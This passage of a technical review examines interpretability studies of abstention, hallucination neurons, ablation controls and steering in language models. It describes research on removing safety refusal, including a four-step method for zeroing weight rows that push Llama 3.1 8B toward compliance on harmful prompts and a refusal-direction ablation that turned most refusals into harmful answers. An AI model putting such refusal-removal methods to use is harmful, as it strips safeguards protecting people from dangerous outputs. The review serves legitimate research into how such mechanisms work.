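| Llama 3.1 8B (3 selected), AmbigQA | 0% | 52.0% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (3 selected), SituatedQA | 0% | 50.4% | 74.0% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B (1 selected), AmbigQA | 0% | 13.2% | 28.8% | 53.6% |
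| Gemma 7B (1 selected), SituatedQA | 0% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

The baselines are zero because Zhang and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered directly. A rate of zero can only rise, so any intervention that made the replies less predictable would seem to increase abstention. The figures also do not show how far steering would raise the abstention rate on an ordinary mix of questions.

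Two further tests make random disruption a poor explanation. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same steering to questions on which the models had abstained, they still abstained on 92.6% to 98.8% of them. Reversing the vector made Llama answer more than half of such questions, and the other two models about a fifth. The effect therefore depends on the direction of steering, and steering is enough to shift abstention both ways.

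The evidence that a few coordinates produce most of the full vector's effect is good only for Llama on AmbigQA, where three of them produced 83% of it. On SituatedQA they produced 54%, and the single coordinates in Mistral and Gemma produced between 20% and 32%. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the gain per neuron, which makes the small sets look up to 100 times as efficient. But PCA gives the largest entries to the coordinates that vary most, so three coordinates can contain much of the vector's length. A fairer comparison would add a vector of the same length in three other coordinates, but the study doesn't report one.

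The steered replies also raise doubts about what the vector represents. When asked who the current prime minister of Iraq is, the steered Gemma replied that it had no access to real-time information. The judge's instructions count this as an abstention, but the reply doesn't mention any ambiguity. The vector may make the models more likely to abstain in general. Zhang and colleagues propose steering only when the probe classifies a question as ambiguous, and they did not measure how often steering makes a model refuse a clear question.

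### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that predict hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. Because they excluded questions on which the model said it did not know, their probe contrasts wrong answers with right ones rather than answering with abstaining.

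Instead of raw activations, the probe uses a measure called CETT, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. For a neuron with activation $a_j$ and output vector $w_j$, in a block whose total output is $m$,

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 2, its output vector has length 0.5 and the block's output has length 20, then its CETT is 1/20, or 0.05. An activation of −2 gives the same value, because CETT ignores sign. CETT measures only a neuron's share of one layer's output, so a neuron can have a high CETT without affecting the answer.

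Gao and colleagues averaged CETT over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over the rest of the reply. They trained an L1 probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false replies from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all MLP neurons. That is about nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 160 in Mistral 7B. The table shows how accurately the probes classified new answers, with figures in brackets for probes using the same number of random neurons. The evaluation sets contained equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%.

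| | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedicine) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
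| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The H-Neurons did clearly better than random neurons in every test except Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented entities, where they did worse than chance. These results are impressive for so few neurons, though an accuracy of 70% to 84% on TriviaQA still leaves many errors. The random neurons also usually did better than chance, so other neurons must carry some information about whether an answer is false.

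To test whether the H-Neurons control behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They hypothesised that these neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when this makes the answer less truthful. They therefore measured four kinds of compliance, but did not report how the scaling changed the rate of ordinary factual errors. The first test, FalseQA, uses questions with false premises, such as one about a cat's feathers. The second, FaithEval, tests whether the model follows a misleading passage. The third measures whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user expresses doubt, and the fourth whether it complies with harmful requests.

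Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Some curves were uneven, and in Gemma 3 4B the tendency to abandon correct answers rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushed activations outside their normal range.

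The result on false premises is the most relevant to abstention, because a model that rejects a premise is withholding the answer the user asked for. Because FaithEval counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the supplied passage, amplifying the neurons raised the models' scores on it. A damaged model would be unlikely to improve in this way, so the result helps to rule out simple damage. But Gao and colleagues report no experiment that scaled random neurons, so it is hard to know how much of the change is particular to H-Neurons. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed, so good performance there under suppression is partly a product of the selection.

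### Altering the neurons and counting errors

Two later studies repeated the selection procedure, with some changes, and measured factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained separate probes on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.783 when they tested a probe on its own domain but only 0.563 when they tested it on another. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the probe for code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually rated right answers as more likely to be errors than wrong answers.

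They then scaled the neurons in three of the models, using 200 questions for each of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), a net increase of about seven wrong answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points, and scaling random neurons changed almost nothing. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are useful as markers of hallucination but are not sufficient to control it.

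Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The predictions held up again, with AUROCs from 0.612 to 0.974 on three sets of factual questions. Their probes also transferred better than Vaddi and Vaddi's. For example, a probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ. The three sets all ask open-ended questions, whereas five of Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains are multiple-choice or classification tasks. Some of the failure to transfer in the earlier study may therefore come from the change of format rather than subject.

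The effect on accuracy was small, as the share of correct answers shows:

| | Unchanged | H-Neurons zeroed | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA (9 neurons) | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ (7 neurons) | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues interpret these results as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect as a group. Accuracy fell significantly after zeroing in both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). But those tests compare zeroing with no intervention, and zeroing random neurons also changed accuracy, by −1.4 points in Gemma and by +1.8 in MedGemma, where the change was twice as large as the H-Neurons' effect. The fall in accuracy is also surprising, because removing neurons that promote false answers should not make a model less accurate.

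Cavus and colleagues counted any explicit refusal as incorrect when they collected their data. If they scored the interventions the same way, the fall in accuracy could reflect more abstentions, more false answers or both.

Their strongest evidence concerns the selection of neurons. Of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 correlated more strongly than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out, like the two units in the example above. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the sets overlapped only partly, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.45 to 0.69. (Jaccard similarity is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two sets of nine with six in common score 6/12, or 0.5.) When they switched from an L1 to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the L1 neurons remained near the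 top of the ranking.

No neuron was selected for all three datasets, but TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, far more than chance would produce. One of these four, in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the procedure finds part of a larger group of correlated neurons, and that the neurons it selects do not uniquely encode hallucination.

### Medical answers and citations

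*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in medicine. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes predicted wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Neurons chosen for their individual predictive power outperformed random ones only in small sets. With about 300 neurons, a random set did equally well.

Those AUROCs are less impressive than they look because the four question sets differed greatly in difficulty. Meditron-7B got 74% of questions wrong in one set and 5% in another. Based on the study's counts, a detector that used only which set a question came from would score 0.77 for this model, compared with 0.80 for the actual probe. Within the two sets of exam questions, Meditron's probes scored only about 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B's probes scored from 0.785 to 0.974 within individual sets, so their signal is more convincing.

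Vankadaru and colleagues then steered the models in 16 combinations of model and dataset. Steering with the selected neurons or directions did not differ significantly from the controls in any combination after correction for multiple tests. Some of the tests were weak because they had fewer than 50 wrong answers, and most of the steering took place in a single layer. The experiments therefore count against strong control from that layer, but not against control spread over several layers.

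Citations provide the best evidence that such neurons can affect factual errors. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to list academic papers from memory and trained a separate probe for each part of a citation. They used an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and so is more likely to keep correlated neurons together. They also repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits. The number of neurons left ranged from 30 for digital identifiers to 224 for titles.

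Zeroing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four reduced the share to 4.7%. The improvement from zeroing is encouraging, but each condition had only about 100 references, so it amounts to six or seven more correct titles. Over all five parts of a citation, the advantage over zeroing random neurons was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

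The collapse under amplification is large but harder to interpret. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct author lists to zero and correct identifiers to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a specific effect on titles. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison. They found that 99% of the outputs still had the required format, but a badly disrupted model can still produce well-formatted citations.

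### Whether the results conflict

The five studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they found.

| | Models | Neurons altered | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six, 4 to 70 billion parameters | At most 0.035% of MLP neurons | Compliance, including acceptance of false premises | Rose with scaling; no random control |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three, 3 to 8 billion | Under 0.1% | Wrong answers in six domains | Almost none |
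| Cavus and colleagues | Two, 4 billion | 9 and 7 | Correct factual answers | Fell by 2.4 and 0.9 points when zeroed |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Four, 7 to 8 billion | Selected neurons, mostly in one layer | Correct medical answers | No significant advantage over controls |
| Chen and colleagues | One, 32 billion | 30 to 224 | Correct parts of citations | Titles improved by 6.5 points when zeroed |

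Model size alone can't explain the disagreement between Gao and colleagues and the two follow-ups, because the studies share some models. Vaddi and Vaddi tested two models from the original study, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Cavus and colleagues tested a third, Gemma 3 4B. The number of neurons may matter more. Going by the share they published, Gao and colleagues altered about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, roughly four times as many as Cavus and colleagues did. Each group also selected its own neurons, so the sets differed, and Vaddi and Vaddi used a version of CETT that does not divide by the block's output.

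The studies differ most in the outcome they measure. Neither follow-up repeated the tests with false premises or misleading passages. A set of neurons could make a model more willing to go along with a question without changing which facts it can recall. Most of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks also require a choice from a fixed list, so a change in compliance would be hard to detect. Their null result is therefore compatible with the claim about over-compliance. It is harder to reconcile with the broader idea that suppressing H-Neurons would reduce factual errors. Gao and colleagues raise this as a possible application but warn that simple suppression is not enough.

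The same change in behaviour can look like an improvement on one measure and a deterioration on another. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and suppressing some neurons turns two of the right answers and five of the wrong ones into "I don't know". Accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, about as much as in Gemma. But wrong answers fall from 50 to 45, and conditional accuracy rises from 50% to 51.6%. If abstentions count as errors, the error rate rises from 50% to 52%. To find out whether H-Neurons affect knowledge or the willingness to answer, an experiment would have to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and compare the neurons with random ones from the same layers.

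## Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A claim that certain neurons control abstention can mean that they are sufficient for it, necessary for it, or specific to it, and each meaning needs its own kind of experiment. Let $S$ be a set of units or a direction.

- **Sufficiency.** Setting $S$ to a suitable value makes the model abstain on questions it would otherwise answer. Steering and patching test this.
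- **Necessity.** Removing the contribution of $S$ makes the model answer questions on which it would otherwise abstain. Ablation tests this.
- **Specificity.** Intervening on $S$ changes abstention and little else, and the same intervention on comparable units leaves abstention alone. Testing this takes control experiments.

The same definitions apply to answering if the two behaviours trade places.

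*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines sufficiency more strictly, requiring that the behaviour occur when only $S$ is active. The test it proposes is weaker than this definition, because it patches $S$ into a model whose other components are still running. Steering also leaves the other components running, so it can't establish sufficiency in this stricter sense either.

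A component can be sufficient for abstention without being necessary, or necessary without being specific. Suppose a model abstains whenever $d + u > 2$, where $d$ is a positive number measuring doubt about the question and $u$ is the activation of one unit. On ordinary questions, $u$ stays between 0 and 0.1. Adding 3 to $u$ makes the model abstain on every question, so the unit is sufficient. Setting $u$ to zero changes a reply only when $d$ is between 1.9 and 2, so the unit is almost never necessary. By contrast, the matrix that converts the final vector into logits is necessary for abstention, but it isn't specific to abstention because the model needs it for every reply.

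### Steering and ordinary use

Steering a model into a behaviour shows that a component can cause the behaviour, but not that it does so in ordinary use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful steering vector as a control handle. A researcher needs further evidence to claim that the model itself represents refusal or honesty along that vector. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could imply more than the experiments supported. They classified claims by verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so the audit measures wording and not how many claims are false.

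One difficulty is that steering may bypass the computation that would normally produce an activation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are an extreme case. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that learned patches can have effects of this kind in unmodified models on natural tasks, mostly through attention. Liu and Chen's experiments are therefore less reassuring, because they looked for abnormal activity in MLP neurons.

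The role experiments also used doses much larger than ordinary differences. Huang and colleagues mostly added four times the average difference between expert and non-expert at each of nine consecutive layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If a coordinate has the same average difference in all nine layers and no layer counteracts the additions, they add up to 36 times that difference by layer 19.

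The unpruned difference, by contrast, began to reduce abstention at a strength of 1 in a single middle layer. The comparison is rough because that experiment covered only four subjects, but it suggests that the chosen coordinates carry only part of what the role prompt normally changes. Patching could measure that part by setting these coordinates in the non-expert role to the values they take on the same question in the expert role, then checking how much of the 38-point difference in abstention disappears.

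### Zeroing the role-sensitive coordinates

To test necessity, Huang and colleagues set their coordinates to zero in Llama 3 8B, in the middle layers alone or in every layer. They measured accuracy on MMLU with and without the answer option "E) I am not sure".

| | Abstained | Right, with option E | Right, without option E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert, unchanged | 44.77% | 38.65% | 62.80% |
| Non-expert, middle layers zeroed | 23.25% | 49.36% | 60.39% |
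| Non-expert, all layers zeroed | 14.23% | 39.10% | 47.32% |
| Expert, unchanged | 6.87% | 63.01% | 65.80% |
| Expert, middle layers zeroed | 4.02% | 63.04% | 65.27% |
| Expert, all layers zeroed | 5.97% | 43.44% | 47.88% |

Zeroing the coordinates lowered abstention in both roles. This is surprising because adding the role vector makes the model more likely to answer, and subtracting three times the vector raised abstention in both roles, so removing the coordinates might be expected to raise it too. Huang and colleagues infer that in the non-expert role the coordinates act as a "suppression lock" that zeroing releases, while the expert role has no such lock and is robust to the ablation.

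The table supports a more limited claim about necessity, because about half of the role's effect survived zeroing the coordinates. The two roles differed by 37.9 points in abstention before zeroing and by 19.2 points after. Zeroing gives the coordinates the same value in both roles, so the remaining difference must come through another route, such as other coordinates or attention to the words that assign the role. The share of the effect that normally passes through these coordinates could be larger or smaller than half, since other components may compensate for an ablation and zero may be an abnormal value.

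The evidence that the expert is robust depends on how one measures the change. The expert's abstention rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points, compared with 21.5 for the non-expert, but the relative declines were similar, at 41% and 48%. Much of the gap in percentage points arises because the expert rarely abstained to begin with.

Huang and colleagues also measure what they call the confidence-capability gap, which is accuracy without option E minus accuracy with it. Zeroing the middle layers narrowed the non-expert's gap from 24.15 to 11.03 points. Accuracy rose by 10.71 points with E and fell by 2.41 points without it. Zeroing every layer narrowed the gap further, to 8.22 points, but almost entirely by making the model worse at the questions, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the model abstains less.

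The new answers were less accurate than those from steering. The non-expert answered 21.5 more questions per 100 and got 10.7 more right, or about 50%, compared with 60% when Huang and colleagues added the vector. The expert answered 2.85 more per 100 and got only 0.03 more right. Guessing would have added about 0.7, so zeroing probably turned a few of the expert's right answers into wrong ones.

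### Which side of zero?

Zero may lie beyond the expert's usual values, so that zeroing the expert pushes both roles toward answering. This would be a simpler explanation than a lock, but it is an inference made in this report, and Huang and colleagues neither propose nor test it.

Suppose one coordinate in a single layer averages −1.0 for non-experts and −0.2 for experts. The role vector's entry for that coordinate is then 0.8. The table combines these invented averages with the abstention rates that Huang and colleagues measured.

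| Intervention | Non-expert's value | Non-expert abstained | Expert's value | Expert abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3 × the difference | −3.4 | 65.13% | −2.6 | 14.64% |
| None | −1.0 | 44.77% | −0.2 | 6.87% |
| Set to zero | 0 | 23.25% | 0 | 4.02% |
| Add 4 × the difference | 2.2 | 3.73% | 3.0 | 0.26% |

In each role, abstention falls steadily as the value rises. A coordinate that always pushes in the same direction would produce this order, even without a special mechanism in the non-expert. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a dose of −1 would give the non-expert the expert's value. Zeroing is a dose of −1.5 for the non-expert, so it goes past that value. For the expert, zeroing is a dose of +1.5, which moves its value further from the non-expert's than normal. Adding four times the difference gives the non-expert a dose of −7 and has a correspondingly larger effect on abstention.

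The averages for each role would help distinguish between the explanations, but Huang and colleagues report only the differences between them. If a lock were confined to the non-expert, the non-expert averages would be far from zero and the expert averages close to it. If the simpler explanation were right, both averages would mostly be on the same side of zero, with the expert average closer to zero. The pattern could also be mixed, because the experiment zeroed about 180 coordinates, each with its own averages.

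Mean ablation would provide a second test. In the example, it would set the coordinate to −0.6 in both roles. That should make the non-expert abstain less and the expert abstain more, whereas zeroing made both abstain less. If ablation only removes a block on answering, the expert should barely change, whatever the replacement value.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on grammar tests. The effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama and four other models, whose average activations were very close to zero, and at 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages often differed from zero. This seems to suggest that the choice of method hardly matters in Llama. But the study describes its average as one taken over all units in all layers, which can be near zero even if individual units are well above or below it.

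Individual units vary in this way. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most of the attention neurons they plotted had activations centred on zero, but a minority did not, including one with two common values, neither of them zero. Coordinates selected for a large shift between roles may be especially unrepresentative, because ranking shifts by raw size favours coordinates with large activations.

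### Matched controls

A specificity claim needs at least these controls:

- **Random sets matched for size, layer and norm.** They show how much of the effect any similar disturbance would produce.
- **Tasks that should not change.** They show whether the intervention affects abstention in particular or the model's performance in general.
- **Reversed sign.** Pushing the other way should have the opposite effect, which random damage would not.

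A random control should match the size of the intervention as well as the number of units. Suppose the 20 selected entries of a steering vector are each 0.8 and a typical other entry is 0.02. A control that keeps 20 random entries would then be only a fortieth as long, and would probably do nothing, whatever the selected coordinates represent. Huang and colleagues report that a random sparse vector lowered the non-expert's abstention by only 1.4 points, but they do not say whether it had the same length as the role vector. They report no random control for the zeroing experiment. That control should use coordinates whose activations are similar in size to those of the selected ones, so that zeroing changes both sets by a similar amount.

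A random control can considerably change the interpretation of a result. In the grammar study, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, while mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%. The drop from ablating the selected units is therefore weaker evidence of necessity than it would seem without the control.

Random directions are sometimes too weak a control, because a model may barely respond to changes along them. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, therefore added stricter controls. They built their main direction from the difference between harmful and harmless spoken requests, and the stricter control directions from differences between groups of harmless requests. Removing a random direction changed their measure of refusal by at most 0.02. Removing a stricter control direction changed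 it by 0.47 on average and by up to 1.89, compared with 7.10 for the main direction. A similar control for the role vector could be built from two prompts that differ in wording but assign the same expertise.

Even a set that clearly outperforms random units may not be specific. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task they selected the components that mattered most, zeroed them, and compared the damage with that from random components of the same number and type:

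$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with random set zeroed} - \text{accuracy with selected set zeroed}}{\text{accuracy of the unmodified model}}.$$

If a model scores 80% normally, 76% without the random set and 40% without the selected one, its necessity score is (76 − 40)/80 = 45%.

They then zeroed the components selected for the other tasks. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from zeroing its own set minus the average drop from zeroing the other tasks' sets. If zeroing addition's own set lowers its accuracy by 40 points and zeroing the other tasks' sets lowers it by an average of 38, the gap is only 2 points, so the components evidently matter, but not for addition in particular.

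When Li and Subramani selected whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on the selection method, compared with 29.4 or 26.8 for individual MLP neurons. But the neurons that were important for one example of a task were often not important for another. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were also selected for at least half of the other examples. An average over thousands of questions, like the one behind the role vector, can hide this kind of variation.

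The role vector passes the sign test, but a vector for the letter E alone would pass it too. The role vector does less well on tasks it should not affect, as it lowered one of Llama's factual scores by 5 points.

### Pass-or-fail criteria

Researchers can judge controls more strictly if they decide in advance what would count as a failure. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, did this in a search for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. With a sparse autoencoder, they selected features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, set those features to zero, and compared the result with zeroing an equal number of random features. The selected features had to pass three tests in the same layer:

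1. **Effect.** Removing them makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, by more than removing the random features does.
2. **Stability.** The log-likelihood of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and does not differ significantly from the random control.
3. **Preference.** The intervention favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than the control does.

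The study covered 13 grammatical phenomena in six models, or 78 combinations. In 59 of them, the features passed the effect test with statistical significance in at least one layer. Only one combination, in GPT-2, passed all three tests with significance. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, for example, removing the features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but it also raised that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Measuring only the ungrammatical sentences would have made the intervention look successful.

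The criteria need some revision. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), removing the features changed ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and grammatical ones by 0.046. The intervention failed both the stability and the preference tests, although it looks fairly selective. It failed the stability test because the small change in grammatical sentences still differed significantly from the control, which becomes more likely as the number of sentences grows. The published formula for preference compares the two sentences' likelihoods after the intervention, instead of how much each one changed, and GPT-2 still gave the grammatical sentences higher likelihoods, as it had before. The tests would be better if preference compared the changes and stability required a confidence interval for the unwanted change to fall within the permitted margin.

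With those corrections, the criteria also apply to abstention. In the role experiment, the target is the non-expert's hesitation and the comparison is the expert.

| Criterion | Requirement | Zeroing the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Non-expert abstention changes more than with matched random coordinates | Fell by 21.5 points; no random control |
| Stability | Expert abstention, and accuracy without option E, stay within a fixed margin | Abstention fell by 2.9 points; accuracy by 2.4 (non-expert) and 0.5 (expert) |
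| Preference | The non-expert changes more than the expert, by more than with random coordinates | 21.5 against 2.9 points; no random control |

Zeroing would pass the stability test with a margin of 3 points but fail with a margin of 1, so researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the result. The other two tests can't be decided until someone zeroes matched random coordinates.

### When a prompt gives the same benefit

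An intervention can pass these tests and still improve a score for a reason its designers didn't intend. Changing only the prompt, without editing activations, is a useful check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Zhao and colleagues' method for solving maths problems in many languages. The method estimates a subspace of activations associated with language, suppresses it in the middle layers and amplifies it near the output. The idea is that differences between languages interfere with reasoning that all languages share.

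Punglia and colleagues left each problem in its original language but replaced the worked examples and the cue for the answer with English or Chinese versions. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, beside the gains Zhao and colleagues reported for their best edits.

| Model | Activation edit | English examples | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | +0.94 | +1.78 | +3.42 |
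| Qwen3 (thinking) | +1.27 | +1.87 | −1.73 |
| R1-Distill | +2.40 | +1.07 | +2.58 |
| GLM-Z1 | +1.52 | +6.53 | −0.27 |

In every model, at least one of the prompts matched or exceeded the gain from the edit, though the comparison is loose because the two groups tested the models under different conditions. The prompts also made the models answer in the wrong language far more often, whereas the published edits slightly increased the share of answers in the right one. In GLM-Z1, adding an instruction to answer in the problem's language removed this side effect. Accuracy rose from 70.76% to 74.62%, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.53% to 97.02%. At least in that model, a prompt can produce both benefits, so the benefits alone are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

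Their own edits of Qwen2.5 show why the measure of success matters. The edit that raised accuracy the most, from 62.80% to 65.75%, also reduced the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.62% to 53.82%. Suppressing a single direction instead raised that share slightly, to 64.22%.

They also found that removing the subspace did not remove the information, since probes trained on the edited activations still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists complete removal among the assumptions that ablation studies often leave unstated. If a model still abstains after an ablation, the information that makes it abstain may have survived elsewhere. The result therefore shows only that the model can abstain without that component under that intervention.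 *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats necessity and sufficiency as relative to the interventions and contexts that researchers have tested.

### Removing a component and restoring it

When an ablation does change behaviour, a rescue test can narrow down which part of the removed activation was responsible. The experimenter records a component's value, removes the component, and then puts some or all of the recorded value back. If $G$ is a measure of the behaviour, the recovery is

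$$\text{recovery} = \frac{G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{removed}}}{G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{removed}}}.$$

A recovery of 1 means that the restored value brought the behaviour back completely, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Restoring everything an ablation removed returns the activation to its original state, so the model must behave as before, and the test checks little more than the code. The test becomes useful when the experimenter restores less than the ablation removed. Foo and Lee removed a direction at every token position and rescaled the remaining vector to the activation's original length. For each request, they then added back a single number, the original score at the last position, and used it at every position. Average recovery was 0.95, compared with 0.000 when they restored a random coordinate, so most of what the ablation had disrupted depended on that one number.

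The same design could separate the possible explanations of the role experiment. Suppose the coordinate in the earlier example has the value −1.3 on a particular question in the non-expert role. This is the sum of three parts:

- −0.6, the midpoint between the two roles' averages;
- −0.4, the non-expert's usual departure from that midpoint;
- −0.3, the departure on this particular question.

Zeroing removes all three parts at once. An experimenter could first restore only the −0.6, which amounts to mean ablation. If the non-expert's abstention rate then returned to about 45%, zeroing had lowered it by removing a constant, and the coordinate's information about the role would explain little of the drop. If abstention returned only after the experimenter also restored the −0.4, the role information would matter. Restoring both parts might, for example, raise abstention from 23.25% to 42%. That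 would recover (42 − 23.25)/(44.77 − 23.25), or 0.87, of the drop, so the variation between questions would explain little of it. Repeating the test with the expert's departure of +0.4 would show whether the coordinate can carry the role's effect at its natural size.

Rescue shows where the output depends on a value, but an earlier part of the network may have computed that value. The result also depends on the choice of $G$. Foo and Lee measured how strongly the first token of a reply leaned towards refusal. Removing the direction shifted this measure by similar amounts in four models, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in one model and none in another. A rescue test for abstention should therefore check the replies themselves as well as the logits.

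## Redundant neuron sets and compensation after ablation

Suppose two units, each either on or off, control whether a model abstains. Under an either-or rule, the model abstains if at least one unit is on. Under a both-needed rule, it abstains only if both are on. The table shows what an experimenter would observe.

| Starting state | Intervention | Either-or rule | Both-needed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
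| Both on (model abstains) | Turn one off | Still abstains | Answers |
| Both on (model abstains) | Turn both off | Answers | Answers |
| Both off (model answers) | Turn one on | Abstains | Still answers |
| Both off (model answers) | Turn both on | Abstains | Abstains |

Under the either-or rule, each unit is sufficient for abstention but not necessary, so ablating one at a time would make both look irrelevant. Turning on one at a time would do the same under the both-needed rule, where each unit is necessary but not sufficient. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that standard interventions systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching tests sufficiency when it copies activations from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and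 necessity when it copies them in the opposite direction.

Real networks contain both either-or and both-needed connections. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found that either-or connections typically link backup paths for the same function, while both-needed connections often link paths for different functions that a task requires. They also describe a third type, in which contributions sum.

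The two units may also be on for different questions. Suppose a model with the either-or rule abstains on 100 questions. Both units are on for 70 of them, only unit 1 for 20, and only unit 2 for 10. Ablating unit 1 alone stops 20 abstentions, and ablating unit 2 alone stops 10. Ablating both stops all 100, more than three times the sum of the individual effects.

Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since the 4,096 residual coordinates in one layer of Llama 3 8B form about 8.4 million pairs. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a search that needs less compute. They remove a known component and look for others whose ablation then has a larger effect than before. In the example, removing unit 1 first would raise the effect of ablating unit 2 from 10 abstentions to 80.

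### Different rows, the same refusals

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found that different sets of weights can control safety refusal in the same model. They edited "neuron rows", single rows of a weight matrix that each produce one output number of an attention or MLP layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 78% of the top-ranked rows were the input weights of MLP neurons, and zeroing one of these rows switches off its neuron.

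They chose the rows in four steps:

1. Measure how strongly the model leans towards refusing, as the average logit of openings such as "Unfortunately" minus that of openings such as "Sure".
2. Estimate how much each row raises or lowers this measure, using an attribution method.
3. Favour rows that push towards compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, with a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text.
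4. Set the highest-scoring rows to zero permanently.

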